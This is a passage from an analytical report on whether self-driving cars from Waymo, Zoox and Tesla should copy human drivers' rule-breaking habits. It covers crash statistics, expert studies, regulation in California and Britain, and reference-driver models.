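| Developer | Method | Stated policy | Documented reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A large learned model, with a separate layer that checks its paths | "Cautious, and defensive" in 2019; "confidently assertive" in 2025 | Made its cars bolder through software updates |
| Zoox | Not described in its recall report | Some manoeuvres common among human drivers do not meet its standards | Updated its software twice in late 2025 to prevent unnecessary line crossings |
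| Tesla | Now an end-to-end network; the rolling stop had seven written conditions | The owner picks a speed profile and, except in Robotaxis, supervises the car | Introduced rolling stops in 2020 and decided to disable them in January 2022 |

Waymo made its cars drive more like people, while Zoox and Tesla each removed some human habits from theirs. This contrast may come more from the records than from the companies. Zoox and Tesla had to file reports because they had decided that a behaviour was a safety defect. Waymo had no such reason to report that its cars were becoming more assertive, so the public learned of it from a professor, some passengers and two interviews.

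### Whether greater assertiveness cost safety

Waymo's crash figures contain no sign that its cars have become more dangerous. The company compares them with figures for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. Each row of the table includes all the driverless miles in the rows above it.

| Miles driven through | Total driverless miles | Crashes with serious or fatal injuries | Crashes with an airbag deployed | Crashes with any injury |
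|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | More than 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The December percentages come from Waymo's update on its first 170 million miles, the March ones from Waymo's June announcement, and the latest from Waymo's safety page. An earlier peer-reviewed study of about 56 million miles found 85% fewer serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

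The improvement in serious crashes may be luck, because there are so few of them. By June 2026, Waymo had had about three, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The earlier percentages imply that Waymo had already had about three by the start of the year, so its fleet seems to have driven 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 without another serious crash that police reports confirmed. At its previous rate, the fleet would have averaged fewer than two over that distance, and would have had none about one time in six by chance.

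Airbag crashes are more informative because there are more of them. A worked example on Waymo's safety page uses 34 such crashes in 71.1 million miles, a distance the fleet probably reached in the first half of 2025, around the time people began to notice the change. The latest total is 79 in 271.3 million. That leaves 45 crashes in the 200 million miles since then:

earlier rate = 34 ÷ 71.1 = 0.48 per million miles

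later rate = 45 ÷ 200.2 = 0.22 per million miles

The rate fell by more than half while the cars were supposedly becoming more assertive. Waymo sometimes revises its methods and may have counted the earlier crashes differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Still, a large increase in dangerous driving would be hard to reconcile with these numbers. Understanding AI's review of serious crashes, all from after the change began, is also evidence against one, since the Waymos' mistakes almost always came from being too cautious.

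Outside analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare (Quartz, 2026). Both cautions apply to any comparison with human drivers. Using company-wide figures to judge one change in driving style has further problems.

Waymo acknowledges that most of its safety research pools every version of its software. Pooling can hide an increase in crashes after an update. Suppose its cars had 0.60 injury crashes per million miles for the first 100 million miles, and assertive software then raised the rate by 20%, to 0.72, for the next 100 million. The combined rate would be 0.66. Measured against the human rate of 3.77, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 84.1% to 82.5%, a change few readers would notice.

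Other things changed at the same time. The March 2026 figures included Atlanta for the first time, and results differ greatly between cities. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles. The company was also improving its software in ways unrelated to assertiveness, and those improvements could hide any harm caused by more assertive driving.

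The comparison omits some of the crashes that matter most here. If a Waymo cuts in and the driver behind swerves into a parked van, the crash isn't counted unless something also hits the Waymo. Waymo has a fair reason for this, since police records of human crashes also omit cars that weren't hit. The comparison also excludes freeways, so it would not have counted the work-zone incidents that led California to ban Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026, even if one had ended in a crash.

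A change in assertiveness could also reduce one kind of crash and increase another. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes. It had 88 of these with injuries, compared with 169 for human drivers, a reduction of 48%. At junctions the reduction was 96%. A car that stops for no obvious reason is more likely to be hit from behind, so a more assertive car might have fewer rear-end crashes but more crashes at junctions, and the total could stay the same.

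Waymo publishes a list of its individual crashes, so an outside researcher could compare San Francisco before and after the change if the company gave a date for it. But the numbers would be small, since the city accounts for about 55 injury crashes in 82.4 million miles. If half of those miles came before the change, the split would have to be roughly 20 crashes before and 35 after, a 75% increase, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

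Waymo could get an answer much sooner by counting how often its cars make other people brake hard or swerve. Its sensors already follow the surrounding traffic, and these events must be far more common than injuries. The same recordings could show how long drivers wait behind a stopped Waymo. If the company published both figures for each software release, people could see whether shorter waits behind the car came with more hard braking and swerving by drivers in front of it and beside it.

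## Whether a car should copy human rule-breaking

Developers can't decide which illegal habits a car should copy just by how common those habits are. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as most people would. Tesla disabled the feature that let its cars roll slowly through stop signs, although most people do that too.

The argument for copying has four steps:

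1. People predict what a car will do from what drivers in that place usually do.
2. A car that departs from local habit therefore surprises them.
3. Surprise causes delay and crashes.
4. So a car should follow local habit, even against the letter of the law.

Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, come close to this position. They define socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and meeting the expectations of other road users, including "formal and informal traffic rules". The dispute is only about cases where a formal rule conflicts with an informal one, and their definition doesn't settle which should take precedence.

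The claim that people predict from habit is the best supported of the four. In the New York junction experiment, drivers mostly mentioned who arrived first, not the legal rule.

The claim about surprise is weaker, because people can also learn how a particular kind of car behaves. Riley Rojas expects a Waymo to be more careful than a human driver, so she goes ahead of it at stop signs and would be surprised if it drove like everyone else.

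In Waymo's figures, its advantage over human drivers is smallest for rear-end collisions, which gives some support to the claim that surprise causes crashes. But even if all three claims are true, the conclusion also requires that following the habit prevents more harm than it causes. Whether it does varies a good deal from one habit to another.

### Three habits put to the test

Suppose a truck is unloading in a self-driving taxi's lane, beside a double line. Drivers behind the taxi expect it to check the road and go round the truck. If it doesn't, they may be surprised for a few seconds, but after a minute they know it isn't moving, and they are still stuck. They would lose just as much time if they had predicted that it would stop. The best reason to cross the line is therefore to stop blocking the street, and that reason holds whether or not anyone is surprised.

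Surprise matters more to someone coming the other way, who may be relying on the double line. If the taxi needs 40 metres to get past the truck and drives at 5 metres a second, it spends 8 seconds on the wrong side. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in that time. The taxi must therefore see at least 150 metres of empty road before it pulls out, and more to leave a margin. Where a bend or hill blocks that view, a careful driver would wait, whatever the local habit.

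Lawmakers can also remove the conflict by writing exceptions into the law. In Britain, the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. A self-driving car there could go round the truck without breaking any rule, so its developer would not have to decide which laws to ignore.

The argument is weak at an empty stop sign, where nobody is around to be surprised when the car stops. A driver close behind might expect it to roll through, but one who can't cope with a car stopping at a stop sign is following too closely. Rolling also saves only two or three seconds. Long waits at the line annoy people, but the law doesn't require them. A car can satisfy both the law and the people waiting by stopping fully, looking and going promptly.

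Speeding is the hardest case. On a freeway with a 65 mph limit, traffic might move at 75 mph with three seconds between cars. If a self-driving car keeps to the limit, another car comes up behind it about every 22 seconds, or 160 times an hour, and each driver has to brake or change lanes. Matching the traffic would avoid nearly all of these encounters.

On the other hand, kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 75 mph has a third more energy to lose in a crash than one at 65. Drivers are also used to overtaking slower vehicles, such as lorries, which have a limit of 55 mph in California. A self-driving car in the right-hand lane would therefore be less unusual than the argument implies.

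On city streets, the case for speeding is much weaker. A car doing 35 mph in a 25 mph zone has nearly twice the kinetic energy it would have at the limit, and the people it might hit are often pedestrians, who did not agree to the speeding and gain nothing from the smoother traffic.

### What experts said in 2025

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 of the 35 specialists they invited about a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. Each watched a short video in which the car's passenger had to get to a meeting on time, then predicted what would happen next and explained why.

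Those who thought the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who thought it would overtake gave a wider range of reasons, including time, comfort and the frustration of people behind. Several assumed that a human in the car would get impatient and take over, which can't happen in an empty taxi.

Several participants said the car should overtake. Only one said it should stay behind, and that participant was also the only one who specialised in the law on automated vehicles. An ethics researcher thought human drivers would find it "stupid" to wait beside an empty lane.

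These numbers may overstate support for crossing the line, because the researchers did not ask what the car should do. They counted only the opinions that people volunteered, and someone who thinks a car should obey the law may not bother to say so. The two groups are also not very distinct, since the paper describes one participant as a strict rule-follower on principle and lists the same person among those who favoured overtaking.

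An American safety consultant in the study thought a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the limit, when keeping to the limit would increase the risk. But the consultant also thought a car should obey the rules at roundabouts, even where human drivers routinely ignore them. These views are consistent if rule-breaking is judged by its risk. Human drivers' habit of breaking a rule then counts only as evidence about what they will do.

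Based on the interviews, Suryana and colleagues propose that safety should always come first and that a car should obey the law by default. They would let it depart from the law in limited ways when obeying would get in the way of efficiency, comfort or the environment, provided safety is "fully maintained". Taken literally, that condition is very strict, since driving on the wrong side of the road always carries some risk. If engineers take it loosely, a passenger's comfort could become a reason to break the law, which seems far too weak a reason.

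Dong and colleagues reviewed 68 papers, held informal interviews with ten experts from research, consulting, carmakers and government, and then drew up a design for a socially compliant car. The experts complained that current cars drive too defensively, miss signals such as a wave or a driver slowing down, and can't adapt to the driving culture of different countries.

The researchers then tested their design in an online survey, which they sent to expert mailing lists and promoted at conferences. They received 99 responses and used 90, from 29 countries. Although the respondents had an interest in the subject, they expected only modest benefits from socially compliant cars, with average ratings of 1.04 for safety and 0.54 for traffic efficiency on a scale from −3 to 3.

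Respondents also rated how much such a car needs each of nine abilities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Anticipating what others will do came first, at 6.29. The experts want cars to fit in with local customs, but when they rated how feasible it would be to express six of the abilities in mathematics, adapting to local culture and norms came last.

The survey is weak evidence for copying illegal habits. Respondents rated abilities the researchers had chosen, and someone who wants a car to adapt to local norms may be thinking of when drivers wave each other through rather than of speeding. Only one respondent came from the United States, although most of the disputed cases took place in California.

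### Objections to copying

People can expect a habit without approving of it. Many people expect drivers to speed, for example, but don't think they should. A defender of copying can reply that people rely even on habits they disapprove of. A pedestrian who hates speeding still allows for it when judging whether there is time to cross.

That is true, but it only shows that a car should be ready for other people's habits. It can slow down in case the driver on the left rolls through a stop sign, and still stop at its own. One of the specialists in Suryana and colleagues' study similarly said that a car that understands how people informally break the rules can respond to them more safely. Copying those habits needs a further reason, such as the queue behind the taxi.

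Another worry is that a small risk adds up across a fleet. Suppose passing a truck across a double line carries a one in a million chance of a head-on crash. A person who does it every day for 50 years has about a 2% chance of ever having that crash. If 3,000 robotaxis each did it once a day, they would have about one such crash a year on average.

Three thousand human taxi drivers with the same habit would also cause one crash a year, and they would be much harder to retrain. A larger fleet also saves more time for the people behind. The main difference is that the cars all make the same mistakes, such as misjudging how far they can see round a certain kind of bend.

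A large fleet also helps to shape the local driving habits it follows. If a tenth of the cars on a street keep to the limit, the drivers behind them have to slow down, and the usual speed falls. If those cars match the traffic instead, they help to keep it fast. Arguments that treat local habit as fixed therefore become less convincing as the fleet grows.

The third objection is that a company decides in advance to break the rules. Suryana and colleagues observe that human drivers make these trade-offs case by case, while developers have to build them into every vehicle. A driver who swings round a truck can say it seemed reasonable at the time, but a company that programs its cars to do so has adopted a policy of breaking the law and may come to treat the penalties as a running cost. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, puts Waymo's San Francisco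 parking fines over those 18 months at $957,008. That is about $115 a ticket, which is unlikely to change the behaviour of a company of Waymo's size.

A company can't avoid deciding in advance. If its cars never cross a double line, it has knowingly chosen to let them block streets behind stopped trucks. A written policy can also be better than a driver's impulse, because engineers can set conditions, test them and show them to a regulator. Tesla's seven conditions made its cars' rolling stops far more careful than most people's, but the problem was that Tesla approved the conditions itself.

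This objection is therefore strongest against secret exceptions. If a regulator agreed that cars may cross the line after 30 seconds when 200 metres of road are clear, the company would be following a rule again. In a rulebook that ranks its rules, that agreement would decide whether the rule against blocking takes priority over the rule about the line.

Pedestrians and cyclists have the strongest complaint, because drivers developed most of these habits for their own convenience. When a Zoox robotaxi stopped in a crosswalk to keep a junction clear, it helped drivers but got in the way of people on foot. Rolling stops and fast city traffic also favour drivers over pedestrians. The research does little to correct this bias. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study pedestrians and cyclists closely, and 86 of their 90 respondents held a driving licence.

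Breaking a rule can sometimes help a cyclist, though. Three of the specialists who discussed the double yellow line pointed out that a car following close behind can make a cyclist uncomfortable or stressed. Crossing the line to overtake with plenty of room, when the opposite lane is empty, may be kinder than following the cyclist for a mile. Squeezing past without crossing the line would obey the road marking but would be worse for the cyclist than either.

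Together, the objections rule out rolling stops and leave fairly few habits worth copying. Going round a stopped vehicle on a clear road is one, because it frees the people behind and puts hardly anyone at risk. Matching fast traffic might be defensible on a freeway, within a limit a regulator has set, but not on a street where people are walking.

### A U-turn with nobody to cite

In the early hours of 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found the driver's seat empty. Officers could ticket only a driver for a moving violation, so they reported the problem to the company and let the car go.

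Waymo had received thousands of parking tickets by then because those go to a vehicle's owner, but it could not get a ticket for the U-turn. The car may have copied a human habit or misread a sign, and nobody at the roadside could tell which.

California had already passed a law to close this gap, Assembly Bill 1777, but it did not take effect until 1 July 2026. Officers can now use it to issue notices of noncompliance, which are reports and carry no fine. Companies have reason to take them seriously because the DMV controls their permits.

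It is unclear how often officers have used these notices. The heaviest penalty since July, the freeway ban, did not require them. The DMV instead cited an imminent hazard, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

The notices could make copying riskier for companies than it is for people. Police officers overlook most harmless violations. Many drivers count on being allowed a few miles an hour over the limit, and a person's fifty rolling stops usually leave no record. Officers may be just as tolerant of a robotaxi that goes round a truck. But if they aren't, each notice names the same company, and fifty notices for the same manoeuvre would look like company policy.

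Cities also want penalties for cars that get in the way. An April 2026 resolution from the City of Los Angeles (2026) backed SB 1246, a state bill that would impose fines for obstructing emergency operations. The resolution also described monthly public reports on stoppages. A company could then receive a notice if its car crossed a line, but be fined if the car stayed behind the line and blocked emergency crews.

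### Who decides which local habits count

On 14 September 2026, San Diego's city council voted unanimously to urge state leaders to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The resolution called on the legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom to restore local control over driverless passenger services. KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026), published before the vote, reports that it also sought protection for workers whose jobs the technology might affect and supported a federal bill on how companies coordinate with emergency services.

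The vote did not change what any car may do. In *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, Giraudet (2026) calls it a first step, which is more accurate than the headline because the state still holds the power to regulate. The region's transit board had taken a similar position in January, voting 12 to 1 to oppose expansion without local oversight (Times of San Diego, 2026). In November, local transport officials renewed the call for local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station, according to Murga (2026) in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*.

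These resolutions concern jobs, emergencies and permission to operate, not how cars should merge. They are still relevant to whether cars should copy human drivers, because somebody has to decide which local habits are acceptable. Waymo's engineers currently make most of that decision for the 15 US cities where it operates. A city council would know more about local streets and be accountable to the people who use them. But it might ban useful behaviour after one bad video, and each council could write different rules for the same software. A state could set the safety limits and let cities choose rules within them, such as how long a car may wait behind a stopped truck on a narrow street.

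### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that doesn't depend on what most drivers do. The government called for evidence on those principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

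Under British law, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A driver can't avoid liability by showing that everyone else does the same. The standard concerns how people ought to drive, so it gives little support to copying a habit just because it is common.

Under the Act, a car travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This standard doesn't require perfect obedience and leaves some room for judgement, but reading it as permission to plan infractions would be a stretch.

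The Act uses the careful and competent driver as a standard of safety, not courtesy. But under British law, a human driver who inconveniences others badly enough can be guilty of driving "without reasonable consideration" for other people, a companion offence to careless driving. If regulators counted this among the infractions a self-driving car must avoid, a forty-second wait at a merge might eventually matter in law, but someone would have to decide how long is unreasonable.

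### What a reference driver measures

To use such a standard, a regulator needs to know what a careful and competent driver would have done. Researchers can find this out with a reference model, a simulated human driver that they put in the same situation as the self-driving car.

Waymo's established model, NIEON, estimates when a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict would react. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) replayed conflicts from ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with either Waymo's software or NIEON in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move.

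| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Two collisions out of 16 is a small difference, but NIEON is a demanding standard. Scanlon and colleagues point out that no human is as consistently attentive as the model.

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a fuller model, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD estimates what other road users might do and updates those estimates as the situation develops. It then chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Unlike NIEON, it can also slow down early to avoid a conflict. Both models assume that people drive to minimise surprise.

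Neither model measures courtesy in these tests, because the tests start from a possible collision and score whether the car avoids it. A taxi waiting at the end of a closing lane isn't about to hit anyone, so there is nothing to score. If a test did include the merge, a taxi that stopped and held up six cars would get full marks for avoiding a crash. Suryana and colleagues make a similar criticism of the United Nations' models of a "competent and careful" driver. Those models cover events such as a car cutting in or braking suddenly, where everyone wants to avoid a crash, whereas at a merge, what helps one driver often delays another.

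Waymo says ReD could be extended to cover how road users interact, and it has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders could try this. They would need to add a measure of the time other people lose. Surprise can't measure that lost time, because a car that has blocked a street for ten minutes no longer surprises anyone.

A benchmark based on surprise could also favour rule-breaking, even if nobody intended it to. A standard measure of surprise is −log<sub>2</sub> of an action's probability. If 80% of local drivers roll through a stop sign and 20% stop, rolling through scores 0.3 bits and stopping scores 2.3. A car trained to minimise this score would learn to roll through the sign.
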